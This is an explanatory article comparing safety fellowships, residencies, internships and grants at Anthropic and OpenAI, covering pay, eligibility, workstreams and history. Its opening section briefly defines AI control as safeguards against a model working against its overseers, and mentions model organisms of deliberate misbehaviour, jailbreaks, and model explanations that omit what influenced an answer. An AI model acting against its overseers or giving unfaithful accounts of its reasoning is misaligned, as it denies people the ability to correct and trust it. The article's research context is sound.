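# Safety fellowships, residencies and research internships run by frontier AI companies

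## The kinds of entry program and how they differ

Safety fellowships, residencies and research internships, together called entry programs, are paid, fixed-term positions in which newcomers do research with the staff of a frontier AI company. These companies, also called frontier labs, train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The best known are Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Most entry programs last a few months, and they differ a good deal in what participants may do and what they leave with.

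### What safety teams study

Safety researchers look for ways to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through the systems' own faults or through misuse, while capabilities researchers try to expand what models can do. Both work at the same companies, sometimes with the same tools, so applicants need to know which kind of research they are applying to do.

Alignment researchers try to make a model behave as its developers intend. Many definitions of alignment also mention the model's goals and values, but according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), scientists still know little about what goals, if any, current systems have, so in practice most alignment researchers study behaviour. Interpretability researchers examine the calculations inside a model to find out why it produces the answers it does. Researchers working on robustness to misuse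 try to make models keep behaving as intended when someone tries to make them fail, for example with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful text against its developer's wishes. Evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves, often with a benchmark, a standard set of scored tasks.

These areas depend on one another. An evaluation can show that a model fails without showing why, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) makes this its main argument for interpretability.

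The labs' calls for applications also use some narrower terms. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. AI control researchers design safeguards that should hold even if a model is working against its overseers. A model organism, a term from biology, is a model in which researchers have deliberately produced some form of misbehaviour so they can study it under controlled conditions.

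### Why newcomers find it hard to start

Research posts tend to go to people who have already done research. A Google advertisement for student posts in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, reposted by Ogar (2025), listed research experience and contributions such as papers in major conferences or journals. Someone from another field needs a first project to get that experience, and usually needs a supervisor who knows the subject. University students often depend on one adviser's agenda and skills, a problem that *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) raises in its recommendations to departments. A physics student's adviser, for example, may not know enough about jailbreaks to supervise a project on them.

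Limited access to models is another obstacle. Much interpretability work requires a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. Companies often keep the weights of their strongest models private, so outsiders cannot do this work on them. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, lists a shortage of specialists and limited access to advanced systems as possible reasons too little research gets done.

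The labs describe much the same difficulty. When Anthropic launched its fellowship in 2024, it wrote of talented researchers and engineers who were interested in safety but unsure how to move into it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar remark about AI in general when the company announced its residency. Both statements also served to advertise the programs.

### Four forms

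A fellowship pays fellows a stipend to work on a research project. A mentor, who is also a researcher, proposes or approves the project and supervises it. Fellows usually do not become employees of the lab. The Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Safety Fellowship both take this form.

A residency is a salaried, fixed-term job. The lab places the resident in one of its research teams, where she works on that team's problems. Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025) contrasted the OpenAI Residency with internships, noting that OpenAI treats residents as full employees with full benefits.

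Internships and student posts are for people partway through a degree. In Google DeepMind's Student Researcher Program, bachelor's, master's and doctoral students work in person at a Google office with a host team. Google's advertisement for the program in Europe, the Middle East and Africa required students to return to their degree afterwards.

A research grant gives a researcher money, or credit for using a lab's models, while she stays in her current position. OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants were an example in safety research. Grants can also come from governments and charities. They are not strictly entry programs, because the recipient need not work with anyone at a lab, but newcomers still compare them with entry programs, since a grant may pay for the same months of work.

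### Four questions to ask of any program

Four things distinguish fellowships, residencies and internships better than their names do: who employs the participant, which models and systems the participant can use, who chooses the project and owns the results, and whether the lab intends the program to lead to a job. The usual arrangements are as follows, though individual programs vary.

| Form | Employer | Models and systems | Project and output | Job afterwards |
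|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | Usually not the lab | Mostly those open to outsiders | Fellow and mentor settle the project; they normally aim to publish | Possible, without a promise |
| Residency | The lab | Internal ones, as the team's work requires | The team sets the direction; the lab normally owns the work | Often the purpose |
| Internship or student post | The lab | Whatever the host team allows | The host team sets the direction; the lab normally owns the work | After the degree, if at all |
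| Research grant | The researcher's own institution | Those open to outsiders, sometimes with free credit | The researcher proposes the project and usually keeps the results | Not part of the arrangement |

Whether participants are employees affects more than their pay. Employees get a salary, benefits and any protection that local employment law provides, while fellows on a stipend may have to arrange some benefits themselves. Employees are also bound by the company's confidentiality rules, and the company normally owns what they make at work.

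Programs differ in whether they give fellows internal or external access to models and systems. Internal access covers a lab's unreleased models, model weights, training code or internal systems. External access covers openly released models, whose weights anyone can download, and the paid interfaces (APIs) that let any customer's software send requests to a model. OpenAI (2026) gives its safety fellows API credits but no access to internal systems. Fellows at Anthropic likewise work mainly with open-source models and public APIs. A lab may also provide a compute budget, separate from the stipend, for renting processors or paying for model use. A larger budget allows more experiments but does not let a fellow look inside a closed model, so a project that requires this has to wait or switch to an open model.

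Participants rarely devise their projects entirely on their own, even in a fellowship. At Anthropic, mentors pitch ideas, and fellows pick one and shape it with the mentor, aiming for a public output such as a paper. OpenAI expects its safety fellows to finish with a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. Mentors' tastes therefore have a large influence on what newcomers learn to study. *Studying People to Study AI* credits the existing safety fellowships with training junior researchers well, but finds in them the same narrow range of methods as in the wider field. A fellow who picked her own question may still have signed an agreement that gives the company a say over the results, so she has to read the agreement.

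The residency comes closest to a work trial, a period of paid work that an employer uses to decide whether to hire. OpenAI presented its residency at launch as a pathway to a full-time role. In its advertisement for the 2026 round, however, OpenAI says only that it may consider some residents for full-time roles, depending on their performance and the needs of the business. Labs make a weaker commitment to hiring fellows, although many of Anthropic's past fellows have gone on to work there.

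### One candidate, several answers

Suppose a physics student three years into a PhD would like to try interpretability. She writes simulations in Python and has published in physics journals, but she has no machine learning papers.

A fellowship suits her record surprisingly well. Anthropic doesn't require a PhD, earlier machine-learning experience or published papers, and its successful fellows have included physicists. The main technical requirement, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), is strong Python. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship puts research ability ahead of particular credentials and requires references, which her physics supervisor could supply. Her difficulty would be finding the time. When Anthropic launched its program, it was willing to take people with coursework if they could still work full time on the research, which few doctoral students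 could do without a leave of absence. As a fellow, she would study an openly released model with a mentor's help and, if the project went well, produce the kind of paper she lacks.

The OpenAI Residency would give her more access but require her to give up more. OpenAI has named physics among the backgrounds it wants for the research track. As an employee on a team, she could work with systems that outsiders don't see, but she would have to work full-time in San Francisco and put her thesis on hold. The residency also isn't specific to safety research. Residents join one of the company's research teams, and hers might work on capabilities. If she wants to work on interpretability, she needs to find out which team would take her before she accepts.

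Her unfinished degree helps her with a Google student post, since the program is only for students. An advertisement reposted by Opportunities for Africans lists a degree in the natural sciences among the minimum qualifications. Google considers each applicant for positions across all its research teams, which raises her chance of a match but makes it less likely that the match will be in safety. She would return to physics afterwards with some machine learning experience and, depending on the team, perhaps a publication.

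A grant would let an academic new to AI safety stay in her own department and choose her own question. But she would work on it alone, and a reviewer might reasonably question funding someone with no record in the subject. She might do better to begin with an outside program, meaning a training program run by an organization other than a lab. *Math for AI safety* (2026) recommends two to mathematicians, MATS and SPAR, which pair newcomers with mentors for a first research project.

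### Fellowships that are not routes into safety research

In spring 2026, Anthropic invited people from every field of science and engineering to apply to its STEM Fellows Program, including those still completing a PhD. It did not require machine-learning experience. The program also offered internal evaluation tools, which Anthropic's safety fellows usually can't count on getting.

However, fellows evaluate and improve Claude's abilities in their own fields. In one of Anthropic's example projects, a materials scientist finds that Claude reasons badly about phase stability and builds a set of tasks to close the gap. This is capabilities work by any ordinary reading, though Anthropic describes the larger aim as frontier AI "developed safely". Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* reports that the pilot group's tests and datasets now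 inform how Anthropic trains Claude. In a parallel program, philosophers, economists, lawyers and others design tests and training environments for problems that have no single checkable answer. Our student could not join the next STEM group in any case, because the round that starts in January 2027 requires a finished PhD and several years of experience, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law*.

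Claude Corps is even further from safety research, as its fellows do none. They spend a year inside nonprofit organisations, helping them use Claude. Anthropic funds the program, but CodePath, an education charity, employs the fellows, according to Anthropic's *Prospective Fellows*.

The Anthropic Fellows Program has several tracks, not all of them in safety. The choices for January 2027 include safety and security, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), the performance of machine-learning systems, and economics and policy. Grants are not all for safety research either. Anthropic's AI for Science program, which UBC ARC's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025) advertised to university researchers, gives free API credits for scientific work in general.

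OpenAI has used the word "fellow" in two senses. Its residency grew out of earlier programs for "Scholars" and "Fellows", some of whom it later hired, while its current Safety Fellowship is for researchers who remain outside the company. Applicants will learn more by asking what the finished work is for and who will use it than by looking at a program's name.

### What each side hopes to gain

The labs get research done through these programs. Anthropic said in its launch post that earlier projects with outside collaborators had shown it could speed up work on its safety priorities by supporting technical people, whatever their previous experience. It also said it wanted a wider pool of researchers and perspectives. A mentor with several fellows can test more ideas than a mentor alone, and Anthropic can find out which ideas work without committing to permanent salaries.

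Labs can also observe possible colleagues for much longer than the few hours of an interview. A mentor can see, for example, how a candidate copes when an experiment fails in its second month. Fortune interpreted the OpenAI Residency partly as a way to bring in people who adopt the company's mission early and then stay.

Companies seldom say they run these programs to earn goodwill, so that motive is harder to document. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) noted that the fellowship arrived as AI companies faced growing scrutiny over how they manage risk. The timing is equally consistent with a wish to be seen supporting outside researchers and an honest interest in their research, and a company can have both motives.

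Participants want a mentor, money to live on, and a first result that strangers will take seriously, because lacking these kept them out of the field. Some also want a job at the lab. Jonathan Ward, a former OpenAI Scholar and Fellow who returned to join its alignment team, said the mentoring and the company's infrastructure got him to interesting research questions sooner. OpenAI chose him for its own announcement, so his account shows what a good outcome looks like but not how common it is.

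The interests of the company and the participant can diverge at the end of a program. A resident who does excellent work on an internal system but gets no offer may have little to show the next employer. A fellow in the same position can at least point to a paper, if she finished one and her agreement let her publish it.

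## The Anthropic Fellows Program: terms and changes since 2024

The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people from outside the company to do four months of full-time research with an Anthropic mentor. Anthropic says that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. The program starts several cohorts each year and accepts applications on a rolling basis. Applications for the January 2027 cohort are due by 18 October 2026.

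### Current terms

Fellows work 40 hours a week for a stipend. For the cohort due to start in late September 2026, Anthropic advertised 3,850 US dollars a week, or 2,310 pounds in the UK and 4,300 Canadian dollars in Canada, plus benefits that vary by country. It also offered about 15,000 US dollars a month for computing. Over four months, the US stipend comes to roughly 65,000 dollars and the compute budget to about 60,000.

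The four-month schedule is somewhat flexible. Anthropic may extend a fellowship and can sometimes arrange a start outside the usual dates. In the round that closed in January 2026, it required candidates to be available for the full four months. By that summer, it was inviting people who couldn't commit to the full term to apply and explain their constraints.

The program is much stricter about location. Fellows can take part from home, but they must live in the United States, the UK or Canada during the program and have the right to work there. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, so anyone without that right must first get a work permit by some other means.

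Anthropic ends its fellowship listings with its policies for permanent staff, under which it sponsors visas and asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. It adds that these policies don't apply to fellows, but people miss the note. For example, WFH.team's *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning*, a copy of a listing for January 2027, includes a bachelor's degree in its own summary of the requirements.

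Applicants choose among five fields, which Anthropic calls workstreams. Its listings include these examples of the work:

| Workstream | Examples of projects and research areas |
|---|---|
| AI Safety | Supervising models that surpass people at a task; making safeguards hold under attack; model organisms; interpretability; the possible welfare of AI systems |
| AI Security | Using AI to find weaknesses in software and infrastructure so that defenders can fix them |
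| ML Systems & Performance | Simulating, on ordinary processors, the work that AI chips do; building infrastructure for other fellows' projects |
| Reinforcement Learning | Improving training data; studying generalization; building environments in which Claude learns a skill or a safety-related task |
| Economics & Policy | Measuring AI's effects on jobs; comparing attack and defence in cybersecurity and biology; finding early signs that AI is speeding up its own development |

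### From pilot to regular program

Anthropic announced the program as a pilot in December 2024 and modeled it on its earlier projects with outside collaborators. Its researchers had finished about a dozen of these over the previous year, and many had appeared at top venues. One, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested whether a debate between language models helps a judge find the truth. Another showed that a model's explanation of its reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer.

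For its first cohort, Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 fellows for six months and to match them with mentors in March 2025. It would pay them $2,100 a week but not employ them. The program was mainly meant to help mid-career technical people move into safety, but it was open to others. Anthropic hoped every fellow would become first or joint first author of a safety paper. It did not promise a second cohort.

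For a time, Anthropic asked candidates for at least two months of full-time work and ideally six. By the round with a deadline of 12 January 2026, the program lasted four months, and Anthropic paid fellows $3,850 a week and provided about $15,000 a month for compute. It was recruiting for two cohorts, one starting in May and the other in July.

The weekly stipend had risen by 83 percent, but fellows were now paid for about 17 weeks instead of the pilot's 26, so the total for a full fellowship rose only from about 55,000 dollars to about 65,000. The shorter term probably suits people who have to take leave from a job. It also gives fellows a third less time to learn a new field, run experiments and write them up, though Anthropic still expects them to aim for a public output. Fellows who need the longer term now have to get an extension.

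By March 2026, Anthropic had closed applications for the May cohort and was taking them on a rolling basis for July and later. The next cohorts were in late September and January 2027.

The cohorts must also have grown. If each had been capped at 15 fellows, as in the pilot, Anthropic would have needed more than 13 cohorts to reach 200, or about one every six weeks since March 2025. It advertised only three cohorts between May and September 2026.

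People at the start of their careers now also apply to the program, alongside the mid-career engineers and scientists Anthropic first had in mind. In September 2026, USC's Viterbi School of Engineering recommended it to recent and soon-to-be graduates, especially those finishing in December.

### The stipend for January 2027

Anthropic's current announcement doesn't state the stipend amount and refers readers to the job listing. Copies of the January 2027 listings on other sites give conflicting amounts.

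Listings conflict on pay for the economics and policy workstream. WFH.team's *Anthropic Fellows Program, The Anthropic Institute (Economics & Policy)* lists 3,850 dollars a week, the same as before. What looks like a later copy of that listing on h.careers, a Russian-language jobs site, gives 4,615 dollars, 3,440 pounds or 6,470 Canadian dollars.

The higher figure is probably not a typing error. Over 52 weeks, 3,850 dollars and 4,615 dollars come to almost exactly 200,000 and 240,000 dollars, as they would if Anthropic had divided a round annual rate by 52. It may have raised the rate after it first posted the listing. If so, fellows outside the United States gain the most, since the stipend rises by about 20 percent in US dollars but by about half in pounds and Canadian dollars. The later copy also lists a rate in euros, although fellows must be working in the United States, the UK or Canada.

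The copies don't show the raise extending to other workstreams. WFH.team listed 3,850 dollars for both machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning in January. The last amount Anthropic advertised for safety and security on its own listings was also 3,850 dollars, for the September cohort. An applicant would be wise to budget on that amount and check Anthropic's listing before counting on more.

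### From safety alone to five workstreams

Security was the first field to get its own listing. In the round that closed in January 2026, Anthropic ran an AI security fellowship in partnership with the safety fellowship and asked people to apply to only one. It said that models had become useful for cybersecurity in practice and that Claude could beat human teams in some competitions. It wanted fellows to speed up the defensive use of these abilities. Experience breaking into systems or a record of reporting software flaws was an advantage.

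The larger change came in spring 2026. In March the safety listing covered only safety, but by 15 April, when Ogar reposted the new version, Anthropic had opened all five workstreams. It credited the expansion to the success of the safety program and expected the roles to need many of the same skills. It would consider each candidate for every workstream unless told otherwise.

Anthropic also changed the program's stated aim, from "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent" at the start of the year to "foster AI research and engineering talent" by May, when Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* reported on the expansion. Anthropic had previously looked for candidates "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" who wanted to move into safety research. In the new reinforcement learning listing, it asked for people who wanted AI to be safe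 and beneficial for society and hoped to move into "empirical AI research".

Anthropic's alignment researchers still announce the program on their blog as one for AI safety research, and the projects they describe there are in security, interpretability and model organisms. Blog readers could easily miss that some fellows do other work.

The difference between safety research and other fellowship work is clearest in reinforcement learning, where developers train a model in an environment, a simulated setting with tasks and a way to score the results. Anthropic suggests that fellows build environments to improve Claude's capabilities in their own area of expertise, or environments for safety-related tasks. A fellow who knows chemistry might make Claude a better chemist, while another might do safety research by training Claude to report its mistakes.

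The machine-learning systems area is just as mixed. A simulator for AI chips could help anyone who runs large models, while the infrastructure that fellows build for one another could support a safety experiment. One past engineering-heavy project that Anthropic cites was security research, in which fellows' AI agents found $4.6 million worth of exploitable flaws in blockchain contracts.

The economics and policy workstream fits neither label well. Its fellows might study how AI affects the labour market or look for metrics that could be used to detect AI systems improving themselves. Anthropic at first called the workstream Economics & Societal Impacts and now runs it as part of the Anthropic Institute. Mentors include the economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Fellows need Python and a record of empirical research, but experience in economics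 or policy is optional.

Some of this variety was there from the beginning. The earlier collaborations that Anthropic cited in 2024 included a paper on using models that handle both images and text to supply the rewards in reinforcement learning, a method that could make an agent safer or simply more capable. Since 2026, however, Anthropic has openly recruited for capabilities work under the program's name.

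### Who supports which fellows

Day-to-day support for fellows depends on the kind of work they do. Constellation, the outside organization that manages the program's applications, also runs the shared workspace in Berkeley. According to Anthropic, Constellation supports fellows working on safety and security, while Anthropic directly supports those on "capabilities-focused projects".

That sentence, in the practical notes near the end of a job listing, is the clearest acknowledgement that some fellows do capabilities work. A candidate who has an offer but isn't sure how Anthropic regards the proposed project can ask who would provide her program support. If Anthropic would, she should ask what the project is for.

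Until summer 2026 all applicants used the same portal, although Anthropic said it was working to separate safety and security applications from capabilities ones. That separation seems to have begun, since candidates for machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning apply through the January 2027 listing itself, as copied by WFH.team. Constellation no longer appears in the listing, and the shared workspace is now in San Francisco instead of Berkeley or London.

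Anthropic has a reasonable case for keeping these fields in one program. Safety researchers need engineers who can run and debug large training jobs, and a fellow who learns those skills on a capabilities project could later apply them to safety. But she doesn't have to, and whether she does may depend on which team has a job for her. Someone applying in order to work on safety therefore has good reason to state her preferred workstream clearly, since Anthropic's default in 2026 was to consider all applicants for all workstreams.

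### Other Anthropic fellowships

Two more Anthropic fellowships, the STEM Fellowship and the Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship for philosophers, economists and lawyers, run from 12 January to 8 May 2027. Applications for both are due by 28 October 2026, ten days after the Fellows Program deadline, and offers are expected by 20 November.

The most obvious difference is pay. Business Today reports that these fellows will work on four-month fixed-term contracts for $100,000 to $167,000, plus standard benefits. The Fellows Program pays $3,850 a week, so the new contracts pay 1.5 to 2.5 times as much over the same period. Anthropic is hiring more experienced people for the STEM posts. Scholars still finishing a PhD and people with equivalent research experience can apply for the conceptual reasoning posts, but NDTV reports that both must already use Claude and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming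 tool, in their daily work.

STEM fellows work in small single-discipline groups and meet Anthropic researchers every week. They build tests of whether Claude can, for example, plan an experiment, read the raw data and recognise the limits of its knowledge. The tests have to be hard to game, because a model could otherwise score well without being able to do the science. The pilot earlier in 2026 had more than 20 fellows.

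This is close to the work of a reinforcement learning fellow who builds environments in her own subject, and a scientist qualified for either post should compare the two before applying. The STEM Fellowship pays roughly $6,000 to $10,000 a week. The Fellows Program pays less but doesn't require a PhD and normally aims for publishable work.

Location may determine which program a researcher can apply to. STEM and conceptual reasoning fellows need the right to work in the United States. They must attend a week of orientation in San Francisco and are expected to stay there unless Anthropic agrees to remote work from elsewhere in the country. A British or Canadian researcher without the right to work in the US can apply only to the Fellows Program.

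Claude Corps, which places its fellows in nonprofits, involves no research and so isn't an alternative to any of these.

### Numbers missing from the announcements

Anthropic gives a total for the program, but its current announcement and 2026 listings don't include the number of applicants, so an acceptance rate can't be calculated from them. They also don't give the size of each cohort by workstream, so a security specialist, for example, can't tell how many places she is competing for.

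Anthropic also doesn't give the split between safety and capabilities fellows, which matters for judging the program's contribution to safety. The figure of 200 comes from an announcement about safety research that doesn't explain whether it includes fellows from the newer workstreams. Most of the 200 were probably safety or security fellows, because Anthropic advertised the newer workstreams only for cohorts starting in July 2026 or later. The balance in the September cohort and the coming January one is much harder to guess. Anthropic presumably knows it, because the type of project determines whether Constellation or Anthropic's own staff will support a fellow.

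## OpenAI's programs, from Scholars to the Safety Fellowship

Since 2018, OpenAI has run five programs to train outsiders or fund their research. Three of them, the Scholars program, the Fellows program and the Residency, were for people who wanted to work on any kind of AI. The other two, the Superalignment Fast Grants of December 2023 and the current Safety Fellowship, were set up to fund safety research by people who stayed outside the company. None of the five was specifically meant to bring newcomers onto OpenAI's own safety teams, although Jonathan Ward, a former Scholar and Fellow, joined one.

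### Scholars, 2018 to 2021

The Scholars program was for people from groups underrepresented in science and engineering who wanted to learn deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. When OpenAI (2018) announced it, applicants had to write Python, have the right to work in the United States, and know enough mathematics to follow two articles on calculus and linear algebra. They didn't need a PhD or machine learning experience. OpenAI pointed out that other programs, including its own Fellows program, asked for some experience and a longer commitment, and that people with families couldn't always move to the Bay Area.

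Scholars mostly taught themselves. Each had a mentor who met with them by video call for at least an hour a week, answered questions between calls and helped design a project. In return, Scholars wrote a weekly blog post about what they were learning and released their projects as open source. Each member of the first class received a $22,500 stipend and $25,000 in Amazon cloud computing credits.

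Later classes were longer and better paid:

| Class | Dates | Monthly stipend | Total stipend | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | June to August 2018 | $7,500 | $22,500 | 8 |
| 2019 | February to May 2019 | $7,500 | $22,500 | 8 |
| 2020 | February to June 2020 | $8,500 | $34,000 | 8 places; 7 people listed with final projects |
| 2021 | October 2020 to April 2021 | $10,000 | $60,000 | 10 places; 9 people finished |

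More than 700 people applied for the first eight places (OpenAI, 2018) and 550 for the next eight (OpenAI, 2019), so OpenAI accepted between one and two percent of applicants in both years.

The entry requirements rose along with the pay. For the 2020 class, OpenAI (2019) wanted at least two years of software engineering experience. For 2021, OpenAI (2020) also looked for a strong mathematical background and expected Scholars to complete an online deep-learning course before they started. That last class followed a set curriculum, a move away from the self-directed study of 2018. In *Advice on OpenAI Scholars*, iconix (2018), a member of the first class, had warned applicants to expect such changes.

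OpenAI's commitment to hiring Scholars varied from year to year. In the 2019 call, OpenAI (2018) guaranteed every Scholar an interview for a full-time job. It left the guarantee out of its offer to the 2020 class and offered the 2021 class "recruiting support and guidance" instead. Throughout, it described its main goal as improving diversity across the field, and it also hoped some Scholars would join the company.

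OpenAI (2018) reported that all eight members of the first class finished a project and went on to work or teach in machine learning, and OpenAI (2019) reported that all eight in the second class also finished. Christine Payne, later Christine McLeavey, has the best-documented career. She had studied physics, neuroscience and medicine and performed as a classical pianist. As a Scholar, she used a soccer simulation to study how software agents cooperate. She then became a Fellow, was mentoring a Scholar herself by 2020, and managed OpenAI's Multimodal team by 2022. Christina Kim, from the 2021 class, became a software engineer at the company. OpenAI chose both women for its announcement of the Residency, so they are probably among the most successful Scholars.

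Only a few Scholars worked on anything close to safety. Of the projects from that year's program that OpenAI (2020) listed, one measured the interpretability of models trained on the video game CoinRun, and another concerned adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input that make a model go wrong. Others covered predicting epileptic seizures and translating English into database queries. A year later, OpenAI (2021) included AI safety in a list of about eight topics that Scholars had explored. Scholars could use the program to get into safety research, but they had to choose that subject themselves.

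### Fellows and their curriculum

The Fellows program, also from 2018, was aimed more directly at recruiting. *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018* (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman, 2018) described it as a six-month apprenticeship for people who wanted to become AI researchers but had no formal background in the field. The first cohort included people from genetics, physics, software engineering and theoretical computer science. OpenAI gave priority to applicants who could join full time afterwards and directed anyone partway through a degree to its internships.

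Fellows spent the first two months studying a curriculum of key topics in AI and writing a research proposal. They spent the remaining four carrying out the proposal within a research team, with a mentor. OpenAI paid them about as much as selective Bay Area software internships, but didn't advertise a figure. The September 2018 cohort had room for up to six fellows.

*OpenAI Fellows Summer 2018* (Hall, 2018) reports that all six of the first Fellows wrote or contributed to papers and that OpenAI hired "a number" of them. The Fellows included Karl Cobbe, Sam McCandlish and Yilun Du. Du worked on training energy-based models, which score how plausible each possible input is. OpenAI (2018) published the Fellows' own summaries. Cobbe was mentoring Scholars two years later. OpenAI hired all six members of the second class (OpenAI, 2019).

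OpenAI's six out of six is impressive but a poor guide to what a larger program would achieve, because the company was hiring from a very small, carefully chosen group and had favoured people who were free to take a job.

In late 2018 OpenAI released part of the curriculum as *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a free set of code examples, exercises and documentation on reinforcement learning, and invited people who hadn't become Fellows to work through it on their own. A third class of Fellows followed in February 2019, and OpenAI then took applications for a fourth.

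For summer 2019, OpenAI offered separate three-month research internships to students in the final year of a PhD or undergraduate degree. It looked for a strong body of scientific work, especially first-author papers. Unlike the Fellows, who were trying to enter the field, the interns were already in it. Safety was not a criterion for either group.

### The Residency: from lessons to team projects

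When OpenAI replaced the Scholars and Fellows programs with a Residency in 2022, it dropped the curriculum and put participants straight to work on its teams' active projects. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said the aim was to teach the most important practical skills "in a hands-on way as quickly as possible". OpenAI said the earlier programs had produced more than 20 full-time hires in three years, one in six of its technical staff, which implies a technical staff of little more than 120.

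The change is easier to understand given that a Fellow spent a third of the six months on lessons and a proposal, while a resident could spend all six on research that a team already needed. By 2022 newcomers could also learn the basics before they arrived from free material, some of it OpenAI's. The drawback is that the company has to choose people who can keep up without lessons, so applicants have to do more of the preparation themselves.

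The first cohort began in April 2022, with one track for engineers and another for researchers with a record in fields such as mathematics, physics or neuroscience. OpenAI opened the program to people abroad by promising residents help with immigration and relocation, which it had never offered the Scholars.

By 2025 the company was taking about 30 residents a year. It paid them at an annual rate of $210,000, or about $105,000 for the six months, plus full benefits and the cost of moving to San Francisco. Jackie Hehir, who managed the program, said residents weren't pursuing PhDs in machine learning or working at other AI labs. Fortune reported that OpenAI said it had no formal education or work requirements, but that it held residents to the same technical standard in mathematics and programming as its permanent hires.

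Hehir also gave the program's best-known result, that nearly every resident who performed well received a full-time offer and everyone who received an offer had accepted. Because OpenAI decides who has performed well, the claim about offers could be true whether 90 percent of residents received one or only half did. The acceptances are more informative, because they mean that residents who could have taken their new skills to a rival stayed, at least at first.

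OpenAI weakened its wording on full-time offers within months. In its description of the Residency as of August 2025, the company wrote that it made full-time offers to residents who performed well, immediately after the six months. In *Residency 2026*, the advertisement for the next round, it wrote that some residents "may be considered for full-time roles", depending on "business needs" as well as performance. Residents can't control the company's needs, so the later terms leave them with more of the risk. OpenAI still required residents to be open to a permanent job.

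It is unclear whether the 2026 round went ahead, since the advertisement alone doesn't show that any residents started. A San Francisco jobs site took the advertisement down on 6 January 2026, but that may only mean that applications had closed, because OpenAI had planned to start reviewing them and interviewing that month. The plan included several technical assessments over a few weeks and flexible start dates. Anyone considering a new round may want to ask how many people from the last one received offers.

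Safety applicants have another reason to be cautious about the Residency, which has always been a general recruitment program. In the 2026 advertisement, OpenAI described projects that "push the boundaries of AI" and looked for people motivated to discover breakthroughs. It mentioned safety only in the standard paragraph about the company.

### Superalignment Fast Grants

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. That December, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, it made its first big offer to safety researchers outside the company, $10 million in grants for work on the same problem.

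Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. The method works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI argued in *Superalignment Fast Grants* that if a superhuman model wrote a million lines of complicated code, people couldn't reliably judge whether the code was safe to run.

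The grants were meant to support several approaches to this problem. One was weak-to-strong generalization, the study of how a strong model behaves when a weaker supervisor trains it. If the strong model learns what the supervisor meant without copying the supervisor's mistakes, people might be able to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Others were interpretability, which might lead to a lie detector for AI, and scalable oversight. The company also listed honesty, robustness to attack, and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

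Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half of it a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. The fund would have covered 100 grants of the smallest size but only five of the largest.

Applicants didn't need experience in alignment. OpenAI asked grantees to send a brief email every quarter and to release their results publicly at the end. It hoped to pay students their computing funds directly, so that their universities wouldn't control the money. Instead of a mentor, grantees would get access to a Slack workspace with OpenAI researchers and other grantees, and the company planned to hold office hours. It hoped to continue the student fellowship after the first year if it went well.

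One recipient was a group at the University of Oxford led by Philip Torr. *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), from Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, put the acceptance rate below two percent. The grant funded the research of Constantin Venhoff, a doctoral student whose ideas had formed the core of the proposal. He planned to use interpretability methods, supervised by Christian Schroeder de Witt and Torr. Venhoff was a newcomer pursuing his own agenda, which is less common in a lab's fellowship.

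OpenAI closed the team behind the grants in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left. The team was less than a year old, and Oxford did not announce the award until that November. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time. According to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* (2024), the remaining members moved to other research groups.

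The team had also lacked resources. OpenAI had pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, over four years. Several people told Fortune (2024) that the team never got anything close to that. One said nobody had told the team how to count the 20 percent, which could have meant five percent a year, or one or two percent at first with most of it in the final year. In a 2024 letter, OpenAI described the pledge as one to AI safety, which would let the company count work outside the Superalignment team.

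The closure probably mattered less to grantees than to staff. Grantees had jobs or studies elsewhere and received their money as a grant, and six months later the Oxford group was still describing its project as about to start. Those who had counted on office hours with the team would have lost more than those who mainly needed the funds, since Leike, Sutskever and many of the other people credited on the announcement were natural contacts for grantees. With the two leaders gone, there was also less reason to expect the student fellowship to continue.

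### The Safety Fellowship

OpenAI announced the Safety Fellowship on 6 April 2026 as a pilot. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, nearly 21 weeks. Fellows have mentors from OpenAI and can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, which also supports Anthropic's safety fellows. They get API credits but no internal access.

OpenAI announced a monthly stipend without stating the amount. Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026) reported a stipend of $3,850 a week, the rate Anthropic was advertising for its own fellows, plus up to $15,000 a month for computing. The stipend comes to about $80,000 over the whole program. Candidates had to be available full time, and those who passed the first stage took technical tests and had interviews with mentors. Exame also reported that holders of J-1 and F-1 visas with permission to work could apply,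 and that OpenAI would consider other cases individually.

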